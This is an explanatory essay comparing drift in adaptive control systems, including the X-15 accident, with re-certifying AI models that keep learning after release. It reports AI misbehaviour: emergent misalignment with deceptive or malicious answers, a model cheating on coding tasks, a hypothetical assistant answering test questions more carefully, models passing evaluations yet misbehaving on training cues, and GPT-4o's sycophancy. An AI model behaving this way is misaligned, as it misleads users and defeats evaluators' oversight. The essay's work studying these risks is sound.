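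The designer does not know the constant *a*. If it is positive, *y* grows when left alone. The controller pushes back in proportion to *y*, with *u* = −*ky*, so that *dy/dt* = (*a* − *k*)*y*. Any gain *k* greater than *a* makes *y* decay. Since *a* is unknown, the controller simply raises *k* for as long as *y* is not zero:

*dk/dt* = γ*y*²

To prove that this works, pick any number *k*\* greater than *a* and use the Lyapunov function

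*V* = *y*²/2 + (*k* − *k*\*)²/(2γ)

Substituting the equations for *y* and *k* into its rate of change gives

*dV/dt* = (*a* − *k*)*y*² + (*k* − *k*\*)*y*² = −(*k*\* − *a*)*y*²

The terms in *k* cancel, and what remains is never positive, so *V* never rises, and *y* and *k* stay bounded. The equation also implies that the integral of *y*² over all time is finite. Since *y* cannot change arbitrarily fast, it must go to zero.

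The proof doesn't show that *k* finds any particular value. In this example (*k* − *a*)² + γ*y*² stays constant along every path, so *k* settles at

*a* + √((*k*₀ − *a*)² + γ*y*₀²)

where *k*₀ and *y*₀ are the starting values. With *a* = 1, γ = 1 and *k*₀ = 0, the final gain is 2.41 if *y* starts at 1 and 4.16 if *y* starts at 3. The plant is the same in both cases, and the controller has learned only that its gain is high enough.

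### Drift under a small disturbance

Now add a small constant push *d*, such as a steady wind:

*dy/dt* = (*a* − *k*)*y* + *d*

Once *k* is above *a*, the output *y* settles near *d*/(*k* − *a*) instead of zero. Because *y*² is positive, *k* keeps rising. It can't level off, because a constant *k* would leave *y* at a nonzero value, which would push *k* up again. Persistent random noise has the same effect even if it averages to zero, because its square has a positive average.

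The drift gradually slows, with (*k* − *a*)³ growing by about 3γ*d*² per unit of time. Meanwhile the output improves, because a higher gain resists the push more strongly.

In the designer's equation this could continue forever, but real plants contain parts that the equation leaves out. Suppose the control signal passes through an actuator with two successive lags of 0.1 time units each. The lags hardly matter at low gain, but when *k* exceeds 16.2 they make the loop unstable because the correction arrives too late and too strong. The table follows the example with *a* = 1, γ = 1 and *d* = 0.1, with time measured from when *k* first reaches 2.41. The last column gives the gain margin, the factor by which *k* could still rise before the loop became unstable.

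| Time | Gain *k* | Output *y* | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.071 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.031 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 0.015 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 15.4 | 0.007 | 1.05 |

At about 117,000 units the gain crosses the limit, and *y* starts to oscillate with growing swings. Someone watching only the output would have seen its best performance just before then. The oscillation makes *y*² larger, so *k* rises faster. The rule cannot lower *k*, much as Composer's early reward did not discourage extra clarifying questions.

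A smaller disturbance delays the failure and makes it harder to find by testing. With a disturbance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the gain takes about 11.7 million time units to reach the limit. Either controller would pass a test of 10,000 time units. The gain is the slow part of the system, and it drifts out of the range in which the fast part is stable even though the plant does not change.

### The X-15

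One of NASA's three X-15 rocket planes flew 65 times with an early adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller compared the rotation the pilot commanded with the plane's actual rotation, multiplied the difference by a gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A "gain changer" raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, which showed it was close to instability, and lowered the gain if the oscillation exceeded a set size. The controller therefore needed no measurements of the surrounding air. It damped the plane's motions earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s, and NASA considered it superior for flights out of the atmosphere.

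The gain changer relied on detecting oscillation, which it sometimes couldn't do. Play in the plane's control linkages hid small movements. When there was little motion, the gain drifted above its critical value, and the controls shook briefly once a movement was large enough to take up the play. During re-entry, the gain could stay at its maximum while thickening air made the tail surfaces increasingly effective. The gain could also be too low, because pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise all triggered reductions. NASA's engineers reduced the shaking by slowing the actuators and making the gain fall faster, but the gain was still away from its critical value most of the time, though pilots usually didn't notice.

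On 15 November 1967 the plane broke up and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight almost second by second. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment on the wing began to disturb the electrical system, and this continued for nearly three minutes. The plane slowly turned away from its heading, went into a spin and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began swinging the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second. The plane started to break up 17 seconds after that.

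Analysts disagree about how much of this to blame on adaptation. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and the controller's oscillations then produced the loads that destroyed the plane. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction, and that the oscillations probably wouldn't have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when switching to manual control. NASA's 1971 report gives more weight to the installation. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when controlling one used up all the available movement, the pilot lost control of the other.

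In a third account, the gains themselves were at fault. In 2008 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and found that the adaptive gains could not compensate for it. They worked without recorded data from the flight, and their simulated plane never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one did. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight, and they conclude from this that it would have flown all of the program's 200 flights safely. One simulated failure can't support that conclusion, especially since the new controller's equations include a term for exactly this kind of failure.

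*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *Adaptive Control* (2018), a set of lecture slides from Lund University, places it in a "brave era" when engineers flew adaptive schemes without analysing them. The X-15's routine flights are better evidence of slow drift than the crash, because the gain was often wrong on those flights while the plane handled well.

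### The stability proofs and Rohrs's counterexample

After the early failures, Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, researchers sought update rules that they could prove stable, and replaced the MIT rule with rules derived from a Lyapunov function, like the one in the scalar example. By about 1980 several groups had proved that, for plants with many unknown parameters, such controllers keep every signal bounded and bring the tracking error to zero. The proofs assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer knew the structure of the plant, including an upper limit on its order (the number of variables needed to describe its state) and whether a positive control signal pushes the output up or down.

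In 1982 Charles Rohrs and co-authors showed what could happen when the plant was slightly more complicated than the designer thought. Their plant was

2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229)

This formula, called a transfer function, gives the plant's response to a sine wave of any frequency. The designer knows only the first factor, which settles on a scale of about one time unit. The second factor settles about 15 times faster and hardly affects slow signals.

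The controller is *u* = *cr* − *ky*, where *r* is the command. It adjusts both gains, *c* and *k*, to make the output behave like that of a reference model, 3/(*s* + 3). Without the second factor, *c* = 1.5 and *k* = 1 would match the model exactly, and the loop would be stable for every positive *k*. The second factor makes the loop unstable when *k* exceeds about 17.

Rohrs and co-authors started the gains at *c* = 1.14 and *k* = 0.65, which are safe values, and gave the command

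*r* = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t*

They chose a frequency of 16.1 radians per unit of time because the lags in the two factors then add up to half a cycle, so the output goes down when the control signal goes up. A larger *c* therefore increases the error, but the update rule, which is based on only the first factor, raises *c* further. The larger *c* also makes the response to the constant 0.3 too large, and the rule corrects this by raising *k*. The two gains rose together until the loop became unstable.

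A constant command also led to instability when the researchers added a sine-wave disturbance to the measured output. This case matters more than the fast command, which no sensible designer would give this plant, because machines often run under such disturbances. As in the scalar example, the cause is that part of the update depends on the square of the error, which does not average to zero.

In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) describes Rohrs's counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and argues that the field needs to explain and remedy such failures to create confidence in the technology. One of Anderson's explanations is that a model fitted to a plant is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so switching to a controller that the algorithm recommends may itself cause instability. In Rohrs's example,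 the first factor alone is a good model when *k* is 1 but useless when *k* is 17.

### Persistent excitation

A constant command also provides too little information to determine both gains. When *r* is constant and the loop is stable, the output of Rohrs's plant settles at 2*c*/(1 + 2*k*) times *r*, which is correct whenever *c* = *k* + 0.5. The gains *c* = 1.5 and *k* = 1 satisfy this equation, but so do *c* = 17.5 and *k* = 17, which are on the edge of instability. Both pairs settle at exactly the same output, so the gains can drift together as long as they satisfy the equation.

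Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Collect the signals that multiply the adjustable parameters into a vector φ(*t*), which here is (*r*, −*y*). The vector is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers *T* and α such that

∫<sub>*t*</sub><sup>*t*+*T*</sup> (*v* · φ(τ))² *d*τ ≥ α

for every starting time *t* and every direction *v* of length 1. In other words, every window of length *T* exercises every combination of parameters by at least a fixed amount. With *r* and *y* both constant at 2, φ is (2, −2), and the integral is zero in the direction in which *c* and *k* rise together. For linear plants, a constant command can generally pin down one parameter, and each sine wave of a different frequency can pin down two more.

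If the inputs are persistently exciting and the model has the right structure, the parameter errors shrink exponentially, and a small disturbance causes only a small parameter error. Persistent excitation is not enough when the structure is wrong. Rohrs's fast command was a constant plus a sine wave, which formally provides enough excitation for two parameters, but the gains still moved in the wrong direction. The inputs have to provide this excitation at frequencies where the model is accurate.

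Good output is therefore weak evidence about parameters that the current inputs do not test. A year of perfect tracking under a constant command would confirm that *c* equals *k* + 0.5 but would be compatible with any *k* from 1 to 17. To narrow that range, an engineer has to inspect the gains or change the command.

### Bursting

The gain in the scalar example can only rise, so its failure is permanent. Most adaptive controllers can raise or lower their parameters, and Anderson showed in 1985 that this can lead to bursting, in which long quiet periods end in sudden large errors.

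While the output is steady, the inputs give information about only some combinations of the parameters, and noise slowly shifts the others. Eventually this drift makes the loop unstable, and the output swings widely. The swings provide the data the algorithm needs to correct the parameters. The loop then settles, the data become uninformative again and the drift resumes.

An operator would see a long record of good performance, a brief violent fault and then a full recovery without repair. The operator might wrongly blame an outside event. Restarting the test would not help much, since the controller has just corrected itself and its next burst may be a long way off.

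### What the repairs cost

Researchers developed most of the standard repairs around the 1980s, and Ioannou and Jing Sun's textbook *Robust Adaptive Control* devotes a chapter to these instabilities and ways to prevent them. The scalar example is simple enough that we can calculate the drawbacks of each repair. As before, *a* = 1, γ = 1, the disturbance is 0.1 and the loop becomes unstable when *k* exceeds 16.2.

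A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is too small to be worth learning from. If *k* rises only when |*y*| is above 0.05, it stops at 3, far below the limit. But the controller then tolerates any error up to 0.05, and the designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances will be. If the disturbance were 0.8, *y* would stay above the threshold until *k* reached the limit, and the gain would drift into instability as before.

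The σ-modification adds a leak that pulls the gain back towards zero:

*dk/dt* = γ*y*² − σ*k*

With σ = 0.01, *k* stops drifting and settles at about 1.75, but the output settles at 0.13, nearly twice the 0.07 at the top of the earlier table. The leak can also do harm when there is no disturbance. The output then falls almost to zero, so nothing offsets the leak, and the gain drops below 1, making the plant unstable again. After about 200 units of calm, *y* jumps to around 0.7. Later bursts are smaller, and *y* ends up at 0.1 instead of zero. A variant called e-modification reduces this problem by making the leak proportional to the size of the error, so that it shrinks when the output is close to zero.

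Projection keeps the parameters inside a fixed set by cancelling any update that would take them out of it. With a ceiling of 10, the scalar controller can never reach the unstable range. But the designer has to know in advance a set in which every gain is safe and at least one works. If *a* turned out to be 11, no permitted gain would stabilise the plant. Projection also doesn't stop the drift inside the set. After about 24,000 units the gain reaches 10 and stays there, so the controller will probably spend most of its operating life at the ceiling. Adding a dead zone helps because it stops the drift under ordinary disturbances, while the ceiling limits the damage from larger ones.

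Another approach is to add a test signal, called excitation, to the command so that the data determine every parameter. For Rohrs's plant, a slow sine wave on top of the constant command would allow the data to determine *c* and *k* separately. But the machine then has to make unwanted movements for as long as the controller keeps learning. Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name dual control. A good controller has to probe the plant to learn about it, but also act cautiously to keep it stable. Extra excitation doesn't help every algorithm, and in the scalar example it would make *y*² larger and the drift faster.

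Choosing a small γ slows adaptation, which widens the gap in speed between the learning and the rest of the loop and gives engineers more time to notice a drift. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.01 delays the instability from 117,000 units to about 11.7 million. But the controller also responds more slowly when it needs to learn. If *y* and *k* start at 1 and 0, the output peaks at about 1.4 when γ is 1 and at about 10 when γ is 0.01 before the gain catches up, and on an aircraft the larger peak could cause a crash.

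### Approving a controller that is still adapting

Even with these repairs, an engineer who has to approve an adaptive controller lacks the usual tools. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, explains that flight engineers rely on the gain margin and the phase margin, which measures how much extra lag a loop can tolerate. Both are defined for linear controllers. An adaptive controller behaves like a linear one once its parameters have settled under a constant command, and the engineer can then calculate its margins.

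The calculation does not cover periods when the parameters are changing. Dydek considers these periods more important because they tend to occur during complex manoeuvres, when an aircraft is more likely to meet large disturbances or to excite dynamics that the model leaves out. The thesis proposes instead calculating numerically how much uncertainty, time delay and unmodelled motion the adapting system can withstand. These margins depend on the adaptation rate as well as the aircraft, so an engineer who changes only the adaptation rate has to recalculate them.

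## The case that weights and adapters are the hardest layer to re-certify

Some people think core weights and adapters are the hardest layer to re-certify, mainly because a language model has billions of parameters and nobody knows a safe range for any one of them. A reviewer therefore has to judge a change to them almost entirely by testing how the model behaves. By contrast, an engineer who suspected drift in Rohrs's controller could compare its two gains with the value at which the loop becomes unstable.

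The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares two repairs. If a system retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete the document. If training has put a harmful pattern into the weights, someone has to find the responsible parameters and change them without damaging anything else. The post likens this to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. The same weights also hold what the model learned about refusing harmful requests, and nothing protects this from later updates, which can erase safety training just as they can erase skills.

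The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. It may also pick up knowledge of software exploits from security researchers, or learn to recognise test questions by their formal style and answer them more carefully. Repeating the original tests would then make CodeBot look safer than it is. Testing more often is also risky, because CodeBot may learn from the test conversations.

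CodeBot is hypothetical, but a mild version of the same process happened to Cursor's Composer, which learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that updates are dangerous when they are unbounded, meaning that the system can move arbitrarily far from the checkpoint testers examined, or when people can't read them. Weight updates usually have both problems, whereas a memory file limited to a few pages has neither, since a reviewer can read it and delete it. The post treats both properties as matters of degree and allows that some weight updates might be interpretable.

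The post's other main argument is that a model that learns in use loses what the post calls the last-mover advantage of safety work. If the weights stay frozen after release, safety training is among the last changes made to them. If the model keeps learning, the most recent changes come from whatever job it is doing. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but they don't choose their customers' tasks. The post compares this to human work, where people paid by the billable hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. Filtering dangerous information out of the pretraining data also protects less if the model can learn the same information later. One remedy the post suggests is a little more training in the model's intended character before each daily redeployment, which would put safety work last again.

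Most of this concerns products that companies don't yet sell widely. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche expects early uses in which a provider computes updates offline and many people share the result, such as a checkpoint trained on one company's code, internal documents and Slack messages. Each customer would have different weights, and an evaluation of the provider's general model would not cover any of them. Today that problem mostly affects memory, whose contents people can at least read.

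### Tallam's governance-load score

Tallam (2026) tries to put the argument into a formula in *Layered Mutability*, which gives each layer of an AI agent a "governance load".

*g* = μ*c*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + ε)

Here μ is the mutation rate, or how often the layer changes. Coupling, *c*, is how strongly a change affects what happens downstream. Reversibility, *r*, is how easily someone can undo a change, and observability, *o*, is how easily someone can see and understand it. All four lie between 0 and 1. The small constant ε, which Tallam sets to 0.05, keeps the score finite when observability is close to zero.

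Tallam's layers differ a little from the ones used here. Tallam's table splits the core weights into two layers, pretraining and post-training, and "Weights / adapters" covers later changes to them, including those caused by the agent's own behaviour. Self-description is a prompt in which the agent describes its own character, and the agent may be able to edit it. The last column, added to Tallam's table here, divides *g* by μ to compare the layers as if they all changed equally often.

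| Layer | μ | *o* | *r* | *c* | *g* | *g*/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 3.3 |
| Post-training | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Weights / adapters | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 4.5 |

Weights and adapters get the highest score even though they change less than a third as often as memory. Self-description changes most often but gets the lowest score because people can read and restore it.

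The ranking depends on inputs that Tallam chose for illustration and calls heuristic. If memory's observability is 0.30 instead of 0.55, its score rises to 1.04, above the weights' score. If the weights' mutation rate is 0.13 instead of 0.20, their score falls to 0.585, just below memory's. Either change is easy to defend, because few people could foresee the effect of thousands of stored entries, and many vendors release new weights only a few times a year.

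The value for reversibility, *r*, is also questionable. With Tallam's other inputs for weights, the score is exactly 1 − *r*. An *r* of 0.10 seems right for removing one lesson from a model while keeping everything else it learned. But a vendor that has kept the previous checkpoint can restore the whole earlier model, which suggests a higher *r*, and any *r* above about 0.39 scores weights below memory.

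The last column is less sensitive to its inputs. Memory's observability would have to fall to about 0.07 before a typical memory change scored as high as a typical weight change. The inputs are still guesses, but this column is closer to what people who hold this view tend to claim, which is that a single weight change is harder to judge than a single change to anything else.

### Small training sets with wide effects

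Tallam rates weights highest on coupling and lowest on observability, and fine-tuning experiments offer some support for both ratings. An adapter's structure suggests why coupling might be high. For any input *x*, a LoRA adapter adds the term *BAx* to what the original matrix computes. This term is zero only for inputs that the adapter's matrices map to zero, so an adapter trained on tax questions also changes the calculation when someone asks about the weather, though perhaps too slightly to matter. A retrieved document, by contrast, affects only the conversations in which the system retrieves it.

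In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that a company could weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the usual pattern. A developer starts with a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests and fine-tunes it on ordinary data that contains no harmful content and no examples of refusing. The model then typically complies with far more harmful requests, and sometimes the full damage appears after only 100 training examples.

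In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, sometimes arguing for wiping out humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the researchers presented the insecure code as teaching material. A reviewer who only looked for flaws in the training code could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one.

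Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to other kinds of training. Wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as insecure code, and so did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer would be more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When the team mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

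One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Later training on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes those answers more likely. The character's many other habits then show up elsewhere.

Researchers have not settled how common this is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for producing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts and compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy of the same model trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model less safe. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Among 12 open models, however, only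 two showed it with both random seeds tested, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

Three other models became misaligned with one seed but not with the other, which may matter more for re-certification than the overall rate. The seed controls incidental choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same data and settings can produce acceptable weights on one run and unacceptable weights on the next. Approving a training procedure therefore does not show that the weights it produces are safe.

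Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was no more misaligned than its twin, but its behaviour worsened sharply afterwards. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. That makes the problem look more manageable than Betley's result suggests, but the developer would have to test for misalignment throughout training because it doesn't show up in task scores.

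The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained 104 adapters, one for each combination of eight open models and thirteen datasets, and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If *r*<sub>0</sub> is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards, they measure the shift as

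Δ = (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>0</sub>)

A model that misbehaves on 10% of prompts before training and 55% afterwards has a shift of 0.5, because it has moved halfway from 10% to the worst possible rate, 100%. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its wrong answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8's small shift may partly reflect its unusual architecture, much of which the adapters left untouched.

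Domingues and colleagues then gave the same adapters the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. Averaged over the eight models, adapters trained on the insecure-code dataset scored 0.00, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Adapters trained on wrong mathematics also scored 0.00, although deception had shifted by 0.31. Scores on the eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the overall size of the change, but they often didn't show which behaviour had changed. A developer who relied on them to re-certify adapters would have passed some that had become noticeably more deceptive.

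The two studies disagree about model size. Schreiber and Goldstein find that larger models are more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues see no clear pattern. But Domingues and colleagues tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters and trained each adapter with only one seed, so they can't tell how much of the variation is chance.

Attempts to fix the problem can also make it harder to find. Domingues and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that some countermeasures produce models that pass the standard evaluations but still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues from the training data.

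### Combining adapters

Developers often add several fine-tunes to one model. The simplest method uses task vectors. A task vector τ is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from, and merging two of them gives

θ<sub>merged</sub> = θ<sub>base</sub> + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each. The method needs no further training, but a test of each fine-tune alone may say little about the sum.

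*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) gives an example in which both fine-tunes were meant to improve safety. The researchers trained one copy of Google's small Gemma-3-1B model to classify prompts as harmful or harmless and another to refuse harmful prompts, then merged the two using four common methods. Every merged model could still refuse, but had lost most of its ability to tell which prompts were harmful. The task vector for refusal was four to five times as large as the one for classification in each layer, and it overwhelmed the smaller vector even though the two pointed in almost unrelated directions, which might suggest that they would not interfere. The experiment doesn't establish that two adapters could each pass every safety test alone but give dangerous answers together, which would be more alarming.

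An adapter's effect also depends on the model it is added to. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harmless mathematics adapter raised the share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B complied with, which was already 48%. The same kind of adapter appeared to lower the share slightly for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but that drop was mostly an artefact of how the researchers scored requests for copyrighted text.

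Ma and colleagues also found that the merged Qwen and Llama models looked equally safe on a fixed list of harmful requests, each complying with 10% or less. When an automated attacker could adjust its requests to the model, compliance rose to 40% for Qwen but only 12% for Llama. Much of Qwen's weakness was already in its base model before merging, but the fixed test did not reveal it in either version.

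An adapter's approval is therefore reliable only if the record of its base model is correct. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon found that public collections include adapters whose stated base version is wrong and others that barely change the model. Including these adapters inflated the measured interference between adapters by about ten percentage points. They propose an audit that starts with two quick checks of whether the base matches and whether the adapter has any effect.

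### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 went through a full release process and still had to be withdrawn. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the new model was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model flattering users and also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

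The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Of all the cases here, this is the closest to one in which parts seem safe individually but fail in combination, although OpenAI combined changes to its training rather than finished adapters.

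Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but the ones that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was unlikely to reveal it, because people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them.

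The only warning came from some expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive test results, released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had seen cases in which user memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. A tester who tried the new weights with an empty memory would have missed those cases.

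The incident supports this view in one respect. The update changed the weights in a way nobody could read, and several kinds of testing missed its most important effect. But sycophancy was a foreseeable problem. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour already discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk, and some of its researchers were studying related issues. A test for sycophancy is not especially hard to write, and OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding one to its release process. The weights could be tested, but the list of tests was incomplete, which could also happen with a new system prompt.

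### Few releases, with a way back

OpenAI's account also contains the best evidence against this view. The company had made only five such major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and had evaluated each before launch. When the April update failed, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

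A company that works this way knows when its weights change, can spend weeks testing the new ones, and can return to a known version. All three are harder for memory, which may change thousands of times a day across separate users. The Oxford post accepts this for frozen models, whose evaluation stays valid until the next release. On that reasoning, weights are hard to re-certify mainly for the few companies that update them continually.

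The LessWrong post also suggests that AI companies probably won't give the public models with unbounded and unreadable updates, and may instead keep such models mostly internal and release snapshots as often as they can test them. The public would then get frozen weights, while company staff worked with a model that nobody had fully evaluated. According to the post, however, competition could weaken this restraint, especially if open models with unbounded updates turn out to be much more capable.

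A long interval between releases gives testers more time, but it doesn't make each release easier to evaluate. OpenAI's testers did not miss GPT-4o's sycophancy for lack of time. The interval is also shrinking in some places. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time for automated tests but very little for expert testers to form the kind of impressions that gave the only warning about GPT-4o.

Repairing weights may also be easier than the comparison with brain surgery suggests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 small training steps, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But some of the other bad behaviours the researchers measured had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and they caution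 that the method may not work for other kinds of misalignment.

### Looking inside the model

Weights have low observability partly because the tools for inspecting them are limited. In Tallam's formula, raising their observability from 0.15 to 0.25 would lower their score to 0.60, just below memory's. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, aims to make weights easier to observe.

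Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased. They then strengthened the top 1,000 one at a time to see which could make the original model misbehave, and kept the ten with the greatest effect. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

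This feature could also give early warning. It separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the training topics examined. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already substantially more active, although the model still gave 0% misaligned answers on the main behavioural test. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model had become more deceptive but also scored 0% on the same test.

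Later work suggests that a developer might know where to look before anything goes wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same internal direction, and reports that researchers can extract the relevant structure from a model before it becomes misaligned. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced the behaviour to particular attention heads. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of harmful advice, then replaced the outputs of the five most relevant heads in each version with those from the original model.

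| Training topic | Misaligned answers before | After restoring five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three versions. But between a quarter and three-fifths of the misalignment remained, so monitoring only those heads would miss part of the problem.

As of late 2026, published methods can show whether an update has strengthened a kind of misalignment that researchers already understand, sometimes before behavioural tests detect it. They can't rule out other harmful effects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case, because they knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it readily, and were studying a short period of fine-tuning. To find sycophancy in GPT-4o with these methods, someone would have had to suspect it first,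 or notice an unexpected feature among millions and work out what it did.

The Oxford post argues for checking internal mechanisms after every batch of updates. If researchers had identified 50 features that implement refusal, a developer could check those 50 each time instead of sampling from an endless range of prompts. But the methods available in January 2026 described a model at one moment, and the post calls tracking features through continued learning an open problem. A feature that represents "toxic persona" in the tested model may represent something slightly different after a million updates. Wang and colleagues expect that longer fine-tuning may require different tools, because their autoencoder works best while the model stays close to the original. A developer who uses these features to monitor a model would therefore have to re-certify the monitor as well.

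## The case that memory, retrieval and tools are the hardest layers to re-certify

A company could freeze its model's weights for a year and still sell a product that behaves differently every week, because its memories, documents and tools would keep changing. Most of these changes happen without a release, so nothing prompts the company to test again.

Memory, retrieval and tools also mean that people may never use the exact system that was tested. A developer tests a model with one memory, often an empty one, and one set of documents and tools. A month later, a thousand users have a thousand different memories, and the developer has tested none of them. Results from a test with an empty memory apply only to each account's first session, and results from a test with an invented memory may not apply to any account.

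*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new user and a heavy user of the same reporting assistant when a statistics tool changes its interface and the company tightens its privacy policy. For the new user, the assistant may fail once and recover. For the heavy user, it has stored the tool's old format, a procedure that relies on that format, and report templates that include people's raw identifiers. The same changes can then break several kinds of report and leave the assistant publishing data that the new policy forbids.

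Qian and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure *Q*(*A*, *e* | *u*), how well an agent *A* adapts to a change *e* given a particular user's stored state *u*. They audited 15 public benchmarks and found none that applies one fixed change to users with different histories and measures how the effects spread between components. But the two users are hypothetical, and the paper proposes a benchmark but reports no results from it.

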